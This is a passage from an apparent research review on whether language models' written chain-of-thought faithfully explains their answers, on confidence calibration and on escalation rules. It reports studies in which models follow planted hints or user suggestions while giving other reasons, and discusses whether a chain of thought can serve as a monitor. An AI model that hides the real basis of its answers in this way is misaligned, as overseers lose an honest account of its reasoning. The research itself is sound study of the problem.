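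Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that kind. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and 0.04% with it. These are minimum figures, because the test detects only reasoning that produces contradictory answers and misses cases where a model reaches two correct answers for reasons it never wrote down.

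Reversing a question may instead lead the model to recall different facts, in which case its written reasoning could faithfully report what it recalled, even if the recall was faulty. Arcuschin and colleagues give two arguments against this explanation. Models sometimes kept the same facts across answers to one version of a question but changed them for the other. The researchers could also partly detect the lean in the network's internal calculations before it had written any reasoning. They still call their evidence preliminary.

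### Is leaving out a hint a failure?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests treat incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, even though no explanation can list everything that influenced an answer. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed. In one follow-up test, they replaced each failed chain with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many set-ups, and 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the chain had affected it, even though it never mentioned the hint.

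They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain. Let x be the question and c the chain the model writes for it. Let xₕ be the question with the hint, and cₕ the chain written for that version, which doesn't mention the hint. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer from adding the hint while keeping the old chain. The indirect effect is the change from swapping in the new chain while leaving the hint out. Suppose the probability starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.30 with only the hint added, or to 0.45 with only the chain swapped. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so the hint worked largely by changing what the model wrote.

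With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions. When a tag in the prompt gave the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger, as one would expect if the model copied the answer and then justified it. Results for two larger models were more mixed.

A study of medical questions points the same way. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examined reasoning chains in which the small reasoning model R1-14B ended on a planted wrong answer without mentioning the cue that pointed to it. When the cue was misleading evidence, the probability of the wrong answer typically reached one half about a third of the way through the chain. When the cue simply stated an answer, it reached one half nearly three-quarters of the way through. The study did not compare these chains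 with ordinary ones, so the late rise may be normal, but the early rise suggests that the misleading evidence shaped the reasoning as the model wrote it.

Zaman and Srivastava's argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They had models answer each question many times and estimated how often at least one of 16 reasoning chains would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the figure was almost 90%. But a user normally reads only one chain, and a 13% chance of a mention in each chain would be enough to produce that figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). The model they used to detect mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned it.

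The objection refutes the claim that a chain which omits the hint did nothing, but such a chain is still a poor explanation because it leaves out something that changed the answer. A reader who doesn't know about the hint will be wrong about when the model would have answered differently. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) therefore advises against treating a chain as sufficient evidence of how a model works unless something else confirms it. Many researchers do treat it that way. The paper's earlier version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

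### When the model needs the steps

Written reasoning is much more informative when the model needs it. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, copied three of Anthropic's hints and found that every model it tested could understand them in a single forward pass, so the models didn't need to write anything about them. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) describes a harder version of the test. METR gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, with whole-number answers they were unlikely to guess. It then added clues, some of which took work to understand. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin.

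METR examined 21,272 reasoning chains involving clues that the models couldn't use without written steps. Only three chains plausibly omitted both the clue and the steps the model used to work it out.

This result depends on a relaxed standard of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. METR counts this chain as faithful because it includes all the steps, even though the dream is invented. When METR required the chain to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues. Their chains showed how they had calculated the answer, but often not that the calculation came from the clue. METR had also prompted the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual. Still, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*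 (2026) tested simple and complex hints on eleven models and found that the effect of needing the steps held up well.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested the same idea by planting an error in one step of a correct solution, deleting everything after it and having the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small model, then reached a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kind of error didn't cause the difference, because altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on the harder set's multistep arithmetic, about 16 times as often as on GSM8K.

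Sprague and colleagues found that written steps can greatly improve accuracy on GSM8K, so Jia and Mu go too far in concluding that models ignore their own reasoning on easy tasks. In Jia and Mu's experiment, Gemma could still write correct steps after a planted error and use those. This shows that a model recovers from mistakes more easily on easy problems, but it doesn't show that the model could have solved them without steps.

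### Are the reasons weakest where they are least needed?

If a model's direct answers on some tasks are as accurate as its reasoned ones, it may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. The written reasoning would then be the weakest evidence of why the model answered as it did on those tasks.

This is partly true by definition, because if removing a chain of reasoning never changes the answer, the chain was not necessary. But a model can get 80% of questions right both with and without written steps while getting different questions right each time, and on those questions the steps made a difference. A model can also reach an answer instantly and still give the true reason for it. Experiments need to test whether models settle on an answer early in such tasks and, if so, whether the reasons they give leave out what determined the answer.

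In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested when two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, settled on an answer. They tried three ways of predicting each model's final answer partway through its reasoning. First, they trained a probe, a small program that predicts the answer from the model's internal calculations. Second, they interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. Third, they had another model check whether the text so far pointed to an answer.

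On MMLU, where written steps help little except with calculation, the probe and the interruptions predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the text revealed it. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved as the model wrote. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also found that a simple probe could predict a model's final answer before the reasoning began.

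Some of the extra writing was a sign of real uncertainty about the question. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift in the model's likely answer, although they didn't consistently appear at the moment of the shift.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether written reasoning leaves out what influenced the answer. The researchers chose questions that open models could answer correctly both with and without reasoning, then added a user's suggestion, "I think the answer is X." After its final stage of training, Tulu switched to the suggested answer on 90% of arithmetic questions when it answered directly, but on only 1% when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, reasoning lowered the rate only from 96% to 65%. The researchers searched for key phrases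 in 109 chains of reasoning that ended in the suggested answer on knowledge questions, and found none that referred to the suggestion.

In arithmetic, the models apparently based their answers on the written calculation instead of the user's suggestion. On knowledge questions, they often followed the suggestion anyway but gave other reasons in their written reasoning. This is what one would expect if written reasoning tells us least about questions that don't need much working out. But the test was small, the search could have missed indirect references to the suggestion, and the models were not among the most capable.

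Written reasoning can be misleading even when the task is difficult. Arcuschin and colleagues found models reaching the right answer to hard mathematics problems by taking an illogical step and presenting it as rigorous. When the researchers showed a model the same step separately, it classified the step as illogical.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across all its models and datasets. One would expect the opposite if unfaithfulness occurred mainly on easy questions, since models are usually more certain about those. The reason may be what the study measured. The correlation was strongest for answers that depended on steps that didn't logically support them, but an answer the model chose before writing out its reasoning may not depend on any of the steps.

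A chain can also be useful evidence even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. METR had another model read the chains, without the clues, and judge whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99% of cases even when the clue was trivial, probably because a chain that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it looks suspicious. It might do worse on knowledge questions, where even an answer reached without a clue needs little working.

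If the payroll company suspects that the customer's plan affects the rating, it can test this without relying on the chain of thought. It can change the plan in a few hundred tickets, leave everything else the same and compare the ratings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this kind of experiment to ordinary requests. It found a chain of thought that wrongly attributed the choice of a television show to the show's fame, and others that left out important parts of the decision. The same experiment works on direct answers, which have no written reasons to check.

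## Does a model's confidence show when its direct answer is right?

Kahneman and Klein warned that people can't judge whether an intuition is right by how sure they feel. A model's confidence is at least a number, so anyone with enough questions with known answers can check how often the model is right at each level of confidence.

Decision models return a confidence figure with every answer, and an ordinary language model's next-token probabilities provide something similar. Developers can also ask a model to state how sure it is, or ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. These methods can give very different figures for the same model.

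### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

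Here n is the total number of answers and nₘ is the number in group m. Suppose the payroll company tests a model on 1,000 tickets with known ratings and sorts the answers into three groups:

| Confidence | Tickets | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 70% to 90% | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 90% to 100% | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

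The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.07. This model is overconfident, because its accuracy is below its average confidence in every group. The ECE would also be 0.07 if its accuracy were above its average confidence by the same amounts, so the ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

Small tests make calibration look worse than it is. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers with 80% confidence, we expect 16 to be right, but 14 or 18 would be unremarkable, and either would count as a gap of 0.10. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared each model's ECE with the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance if it gave the same confidence figures. With 500 questions, this chance level ranged from 0.002 to 0.049 depending on the task, so an ECE of 0.05 can be mostly noise on one task and a serious error on another.

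### Calibration and ranking

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in finding its mistakes. The model in the table got 77% of the tickets right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 77%, its ECE would have been zero, but the company could not have used those scores to decide which tickets to check. Confidence scores help with that only when they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

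Researchers measure this kind of ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one. For yes/no questions, they often apply the same measure to the probability of "yes", comparing cases where "yes" is correct with cases where it isn't.

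A model's probabilities can rank cases perfectly and still be misleading. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) imagine a model that checks an AI agent's logs for failures. It assigns a 0.40 probability of failure to every log that contains one and 0.10 to every other log. A cutoff of 0.30 would separate the two groups perfectly, but the usual cutoff of 0.50 would miss every failure.

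Jev came close to this when Deußer and colleagues had it detect prompt injections, which are text meant to override a model's instructions. Its AUROC on this small set of 116 examples was 0.982, but it gave only half of the attacks a probability above 0.5.

The two properties are useful for different things. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* explains that a company can use calibrated probabilities to estimate its average loss over many cases, but that good calibration doesn't make a model useful for deciding individual cases.

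### How well calibrated are decision models?

On questions with a list of options, Jev's probabilities were mostly close to its accuracy. Deußer and colleagues pooled 279,925 such answers from 22 datasets and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028. The median across datasets was also 0.028, but the average was 0.061 because a few datasets were much worse. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets.

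The model's calibration was worst on the tasks where it made the most mistakes. On the Emotion dataset, where it got 58.5% of the answers right, its ECE was 0.279. A low ECE on an easy task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on a hard one, because a model that always reports 97% confidence will look well calibrated wherever it is right about 97% of the time.

Jev was not clearly better calibrated than Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model answering directly. Over 33 datasets, including yes/no questions, Jev's average expected calibration error (ECE, lower is better) was 0.074 and Qwen3.8-27B's was 0.075. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B did much worse, at 0.184.

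Jev's confidence was more consistently useful for ranking its answers by how likely they were to be right. On Banking77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories, Jev got 79.7% of all answers right and 96.3% of the half it was most confident about. On Emotion, the figures were 58.5% and 73.3%, so more than a quarter of the answers in the more confident half were wrong.

Subramanian found better calibration when decision models judged other models' answers. A newer version, Jev 1.14, had an ECE of 0.019, while the four generative judges, which stated a probability with each verdict, had ECEs between 0.038 and 0.087. But three of the 14 decision models had ECEs above 0.10, so the format doesn't guarantee good calibration. Accuracy doesn't guarantee it either, since Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge on the main benchmarks, had the worst ECE of the generative judges. Jev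 and Perplexity's pplx-decider ranked their own errors with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.90.

Sharma and colleagues found instead that Jev was underconfident on every main question about their generated tickets and emails. It was right more often than its probabilities implied, but its confidence still separated its right answers from its wrong ones at least as well as any other model's did. Part of the disagreement with Deußer and colleagues may come from the labels. Software computed the right answers for the generated questions, while people labeled most of the public datasets and sometimes made mistakes, which can make a confident correct answer count as a confident error.

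Underconfidence can lead to bad decisions. Suppose missing a phishing email is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The best rule is then to flag any email with a probability of phishing above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Jev classified about 98% of the emails correctly, but it gave nearly all the legitimate ones a probability above 4.8%, so this rule would have flagged 498 of the 500 emails.

### When the deciding fact is missing

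Sharma and colleagues also removed the customer's account type from the tickets. Their priority rule adds a point for gold and enterprise accounts, so without the account type, two neighboring ratings fit the ticket equally well. A well-calibrated model should give each a probability of about 0.5, but Jev gave its top rating 0.89 on average.

The three Kev models had low averages, between 0.28 and 0.51. These apparently much better results may reflect general uncertainty rather than sensitivity to the missing fact, because the models also applied the rule badly when they had all the facts.

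Jev was underconfident on complete tickets, where its answers were nearly always right or close to right. On incomplete tickets, its confidence stayed high when the text no longer determined the answer, and it gave 0.89 to what was little better than a guess. A calibration test on complete tickets would never reveal this problem. Kahneman and Klein described a similar weakness in people's confidence.

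The same thing happened when the researchers removed the correct category from a list of options. Jev's average confidence was 0.99 on ordinary tickets and still 0.89 on tickets with no correct option. When they added "none of the above", Jev chose it only 56% of the time, while the Kev models almost always did. The payroll company's tests should therefore include some tickets with missing facts, such as messages from customers whose contracts set a deadline that the model can't see.

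### Correcting the probabilities

Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, asked Jev how relevant passages were to search queries and compared its probabilities with human judges' ratings. On 2,786 pairs of queries and passages from a 2021 search competition, only 66% of the pairs to which Jev gave a probability above 0.9 were relevant. For one older search model the figure was 42%, and none of the models in the study was well calibrated.

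Developers can often correct such errors with Platt scaling, which needs only two numbers, a and b. It first turns each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero at 50% and grow without limit as p approaches 1. The correction is then:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

If a is less than 1, it pulls extreme probabilities towards 0.5, and b moves all of them up or down. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is −0.8. A probability of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, which become 0.67, equivalent to a probability of 0.66. A probability of 0.50 becomes 0.31.

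Zhuang and colleagues fit a and b to 2,257 rated pairs from the 2019 competition, then applied them unchanged to the 2021 pairs, which came from a new collection of documents. Jev's ECE fell from 0.211 to 0.100.

Platt scaling can't improve the ranking, because it never moves a lower probability above a higher one. Jev's AUROC was 0.861 before and after. Jev gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to 1,006 of the pairs and was wrong about 158 of them. Platt scaling can make all of these probabilities less extreme, but it can't separate the wrong ones from the right ones.

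However, the correction worsened Jev's calibration on average across four collections from other fields, including news and COVID-19 research, raising its average ECE from 0.175 to 0.206. The researchers used a different cutoff for relevance on these collections, which may explain part of the increase.

### Calibration depends on the cases

Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that this kind of failure is unavoidable, because calibration depends on both the model and the population. Suppose two companies define spam the same way but receive different mail. If both send Jev the same email with the same question, it returns the same probability to both. But 70% of emails that look like this one may be spam at one company and 20% at the other, so no single probability can be right for both. Training with a proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem, because it rewards probabilities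 that are right for the training cases.

The base rate can greatly affect how often a model's flags are right. Suppose a model flags 90% of urgent tickets (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). If half of 1,000 tickets are urgent, it flags 450 urgent tickets and 50 others, so 90% of its flags are right. If only 5% are urgent, it flags 45 urgent tickets and 95 others, so only about 32% of its flags are right, even though it distinguishes urgent tickets from the others as well as before. Meehl's clinicians made a related mistake by neglecting how rarely patients became violent.

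If only the base rate has changed and the company knows the new rate, it can correct the probabilities without new labels. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9:1. When the base rate falls from 50% to 5%, the odds before seeing the ticket fall from 1:1 to 1:19, so the company divides the model's odds by 19. This gives odds of 9:19, or a probability of about 32%, as in the example. This correction fails if the urgent tickets also look different from before.

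Molas's argument is weaker when the input settles the answer. Sharma and colleagues drew sets of tickets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the customers were angry. Jev's average probability of anger was 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77 on the three sets, and it classified every ticket correctly. The text made the anger plain, so the base rate wasn't needed to classify the tickets. A weaker model, Laya, averaged 0.14, 0.26 and 0.36, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 60% as the share of angry customers rose.

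When the cues are weaker, base rates seem to matter more. On eight datasets with a single yes/no question, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 0.465, and the correct answer was "yes" 51.8% of the time. Deußer and colleagues also asked many yes/no questions about the same text, such as whether it expressed each of 28 emotions. On these questions, Jev's average was 0.209, but only 4.1% of the correct answers were "yes". Jev answers each question separately, so it couldn't consider that a message usually expresses only one or two emotions.

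A correction fitted on one population can also make a model's probabilities less accurate on another. In *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026), a Platt correction fitted on searches with about one relevant passage each produced probabilities that were far too low on searches with many relevant passages.

Molas recommends that users treat Jev's probabilities as scores that rank cases well, and recalibrate them on their own data. He says a few hundred labeled examples can be enough. That is reasonable when both answers are common, but if 5% of the payroll company's tickets are urgent, a sample of 300 would contain only about 15 urgent ones, so the company would probably need more labeled examples. It would also have to recalibrate when its mix of tickets changes.

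### The same question in different words

Small changes in wording can also change a model's confidence. In *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers*, using a different question about relevance raised Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.075 to 0.224. The question with the lower error matched the human judges' definition of relevance.

Wording seems to affect the scale of the probabilities more than their order, at least in search. Zhuang and colleagues asked Jev about relevance in eight ways, and the Brier score (lower is better) ranged from 0.196 to 0.322. After they fitted a separate correction for each wording, all eight scores were within 0.01 of each other. Recalibration can't fix wrong answers, though, and rewording changed many of Jev's answers on Sharma and colleagues' priority rule.

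Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's answers to related questions are consistent. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but across 480 pairs their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times as much as random variation between repeated calls would explain. When exactly one of three labels had to apply, Jev's separate probabilities for the three added up to 1.14 on average.

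Qwen3.8-27B was much less consistent when the researchers read its next-token probabilities. It rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 of the 480 pairs, while Jev gave both the same answer in 32. A developer can run this check without labels, and it can expose errors that an average over many cases would hide.

### Does reasoning improve confidence?

Researchers have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether reasoning makes a model's confidence more reliable. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that had not been trained to reason. Every model chose a confidence level after working through each question, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

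Higher accuracy does not fully explain this. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version, although both answered about 72% of the questions correctly. The ordinary version put more than 80% of its answers in the 85% or 95% confidence groups.

Yoon and colleagues then changed what the reasoning model had written before it gave its confidence:

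| Reasoning before the answer | ECE on TriviaQA | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

The last row is the closest to a direct answer from the same model, and the model's confidence was much less reliable there. But a model trained to reason may be unusually bad at judging its confidence when it must answer immediately. In the third row, reasoning that only built a case for the final answer did not improve the ECE, so the model apparently needed to consider how it might be wrong.

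A month later, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models become more overconfident when they reason for longer. The four models tested often stated a confidence above 85% in wrong answers. But this study compared different amounts of reasoning, while Yoon and colleagues mostly compared different kinds. Yoon and colleagues also found that forcing a model to continue by adding the word "Wait" did not reliably improve its calibration.

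Mei and colleagues' detailed results are also more favorable to reasoning than their headline. On average, longer reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. The harm appeared on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Longer reasoning made the models more confident there but hardly more accurate, because a model can't work out a fact it never learned.

On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, going from low to high effort raised o3-mini's ECE by 7 percentage points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 2. Because all the answers in that group are wrong, any rise in average confidence raises ECE, so a model that became more confident in all its answers, right and wrong, would show the same pattern.

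Other studies found that longer reasoning harmed calibration under similar conditions. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that it raised small models' confidence more than their accuracy on questions designed to mislead them. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and longer reasoning made them more overconfident. Models that could search for evidence were right 89.3% of the time. Some of the searches may have found the experts' own verdicts, but the result fits the idea that reasoning can't replace missing information.

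The effect of reasoning on calibration also depends on how researchers measure confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually made the probabilities of the answer's tokens less well calibrated, and in one case raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.047 to 0.200. But when the researchers measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, reasoning improved calibration in all 16 comparisons. A likely explanation is that once a model has written "so the answer is B" in its reasoning, it is almost certain to give B as its final answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound, but repeated attempts can still reach different conclusions.

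Certain phrases can also raise a model's confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identified phrases that tended to make models overconfident, and suppressing them improved calibration. Training also matters. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models on questions about videos that didn't contain the answers. Thinking made one model 4 to 13 percentage points more likely to decline to answer, but made another less likely to decline.

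Mei and colleagues gave a model's chain of thought to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws and give a new confidence figure. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

The models in the 2025 studies are now old, and there is less evidence on current ones. In Subramanian's study, GPT-5.6 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.075 without reasoning and 0.038 with it. The comparison isn't exact because the reasoning version ran on fewer benchmarks.

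*CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model's confidence before reasoning can estimate only how likely the model is to solve the question, while its confidence afterwards can estimate whether the particular answer it reached is correct. Training a model to give both estimates, each with its own target, improved calibration on mathematics and question answering without much loss of accuracy. Because the first estimate is available before the model reasons, a developer could use it to decide which questions are worth the extra computation.

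## When should a direct answer be escalated?

Escalation means passing a case from a direct answer to slower reasoning, a stronger model or a person. It takes extra time and money, so it makes sense only if the second answer is sufficiently more likely to be right. Developers usually escalate when the model's confidence is low, but low confidence in the first answer doesn't show that the second would be better.

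### The escalation rule

Suppose the direct answer is right with probability p, and the slower route is right with probability q on the same case. An error costs L, and the slower route costs c more than the direct answer. Keeping the direct answer has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, while escalating has an expected cost of (1 − q)L + c. Escalating is therefore cheaper when:

(q − p)L > c

Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss of 100 (L) and escalating adds a loss of 1 (c). If the direct answer has a 0.90 probability of being correct (p) and the step-by-step answer has a 0.95 probability (q), escalating reduces the expected loss from errors by 5, which is more than the 1 it adds, so it is worthwhile. If p is 0.98 and q is 0.985, the reduction is only 0.5, so the direct answer should stand. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proved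 that no other way of choosing between two models has a lower expected loss than this rule, provided the developer knows p and q for every case.

Only the ratio of c to L matters. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a judgment by GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model, cost about 1.2 cents and one by Jev about 0.004 cents. If a wrong judgment costs $1, escalating from Jev to GPT-6 pays when it raises the chance of being right by more than 1.2 percentage points. If a wrong judgment costs 10 cents, the threshold is 12 points.

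### Why low confidence is not enough

Confidence estimates p but contains no information about q. Suppose the payroll company has two doubtful tickets. The first depends on a contract that no model can see, so p is 0.55 and q is 0.555. The second requires counting days, so p is 0.80 and q is 0.97. The direct answer to the first ticket is less certain, but escalating it saves only 0.5 in expected errors, compared with 17 for the second.

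Escalating the least confident answers first works well when the slower route improves those answers most. This is true, for example, if the slower route is a second model that is equally likely to be right on every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which this approach can fail. The second model may be a specialist that does worse than the first outside its own field. The recorded answers may be partly random, so that neither model can predict them. Or the cases may have changed since training, so that the first model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy.

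In an irregular environment, as in the second situation, more reasoning can't supply the missing cues. Li and colleagues found something similar when models had to detect made-up claims in a text without a source to check it against. Jev agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 56.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their average confidence was 0.91 and 0.96 respectively, so it didn't reveal their low accuracy either.

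Other responses work better than escalation in such cases. If a ticket's rating depends on the contract, software can look up the contract and add it to the input, which may make even the direct answer reliable. If no further information exists, the company can use a base rate, such as how often similar tickets turned out to be urgent. It can also have the system abstain from rating the ticket and perhaps ask the customer for the deadline.

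### Calculating with the model's own probabilities

If a model's probabilities were accurate, a developer could use them directly to calculate the expected penalty for each answer. Sharma and colleagues tested this on the priority ratings of their generated support tickets. They set a penalty of 2 for each level a rating was too low and 1 for each level it was too high. They then compared choosing each model's most likely answer with choosing the answer that had the lowest expected penalty according to the model's probabilities.

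Using the probabilities raised Jev's total penalty over 10,000 decisions from 1,080 to 2,300 because Jev is underconfident. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to the correct level, 3, and 0.4 to level 4. The apparent expected penalty is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for answering 3 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for answering 4, so the formula changes a right answer to a wrong one. The same formula lowered the total penalty from 8,980 to 5,000 for Kev-4B, whose most likely answers were often wrong.

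Underconfidence would also make the rule escalate answers unnecessarily. If a model reports 90% confidence in answers that are right 98% of the time, the rule will send them to a slower route that is right 98.5% of the time, which costs 1 and saves 0.5. Developers therefore usually choose a confidence threshold by testing possible values on cases with known answers.

### Reasoning only when unsure

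Escalation doesn't require a second model, because a model that can reason can answer the same question again with a chain of thought. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, had three open models answer questions from seven datasets directly, then reason only if their confidence was below a threshold. They measured confidence in four ways:

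- how probable the tokens of the answer were on average
- the gap in probability between the two most likely predictions
- the probability of "true" when the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false
- the confidence the model stated in words

They chose each threshold on a tenth of the questions, aiming to stay within one percentage point of the accuracy of always reasoning. The table shows the measure that reduced reasoning most for each model:

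| Model | Accuracy, always direct | Accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning when unsure | Questions sent to reasoning | Extra tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 68% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.8% | 83.8% | 82.8% | 74% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 79.1% | 78.4% | 91% | 7% |

GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on about a third of the questions but saved only 13% of the extra tokens, presumably because those questions would have needed little reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B, the best measure was the gap between the top two predictions, while for the two Qwen models it was the true-or-false question. Confidence stated in words was almost useless, since the chosen thresholds sent about 99% or more of the questions to reasoning.

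Knowing exactly which direct answers were wrong would have helped much more. GPT-OSS-20B would then have reasoned on only 46% of the questions and reached 85.0% accuracy, 5.1 points higher than if it had always reasoned. The difference comes from questions that it answered correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it, where q was in effect lower than p.

The savings also depended on the type of task. On StrategyQA and MMLU, the two larger models could save 30% to 50% of the tokens without losing accuracy. On GSM8K's math problems, the savings were small because direct answers were usually wrong. A developer who knows that a task involves calculation can skip the confidence test and always ask for reasoning.

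### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger model

Li et al. and Subramanian each had a decision model judge pairs of AI answers and escalated its least confident verdicts to a stronger model. They set each confidence threshold using one group of examples and tested it on another. RewardBench mostly tests ordinary preferences between answers, including which is safer or more helpful.

| Study | First model, then second | Benchmark | Escalated | Accuracy with escalation | Second model alone |
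|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Jev, GPT-6 Astra | RewardBench | 25% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Jev, GPT-6 Astra | JudgeBench | 65% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| Subramanian | Jev, Claude Opus 5.5 | LLMBar | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Subramanian | pplx-decider, Claude Opus 5.5 | LLMBar | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Subramanian | Jev, Claude Opus 5.5 | JudgeBench | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% |

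Escalation saved the most on tasks where a judge can usually identify the better answer by reading both. On LLMBar, pplx-decider with escalation to Opus matched Opus alone at 21% of the cost. JudgeBench often requires solving the problem, so the first model was unsure more often, and the combinations still fell slightly short of the stronger model alone. Jev and GPT-6 together cost 67% as much as GPT-6 alone on JudgeBench, compared with 27% on RewardBench.

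On RewardBench, the combination cost less than sending every pair to the stronger model, GPT-6, and was more accurate because the two models made different mistakes. When Jev was right and GPT-6 was wrong, Jev was often confident enough that the system kept its verdict.

Escalation saves much less when the first model is weak. With Kev-4B as the first model, Subramanian had to escalate 80% of LLMBar items to come within one point of Opus. But on MT-Bench, which uses people's preferences between chatbot answers, Kev-4B was already about as accurate as GPT-5.6 without reasoning (83.0% against 83.5%), so it made sense never to escalate to GPT-5.6 in that mode.

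Escalation can also save less than the share of escalated answers suggests. Sharma and colleagues escalated uncertain answers from Laya, a small decision model, to Jev. On phishing emails, escalating a third of the answers closed half of the accuracy gap between the two. But each request contained several questions, and nearly every request had at least one uncertain answer, so nearly every email still needed a call to Jev. A call with one question cost more than 40% as much as a call with all of them.

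Escalation also affects response time. When Li and colleagues ran their system live on 510 pairs, the median response took 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 alone. The escalated pairs took 2.50 seconds because GPT-6 started only after Jev had finished.

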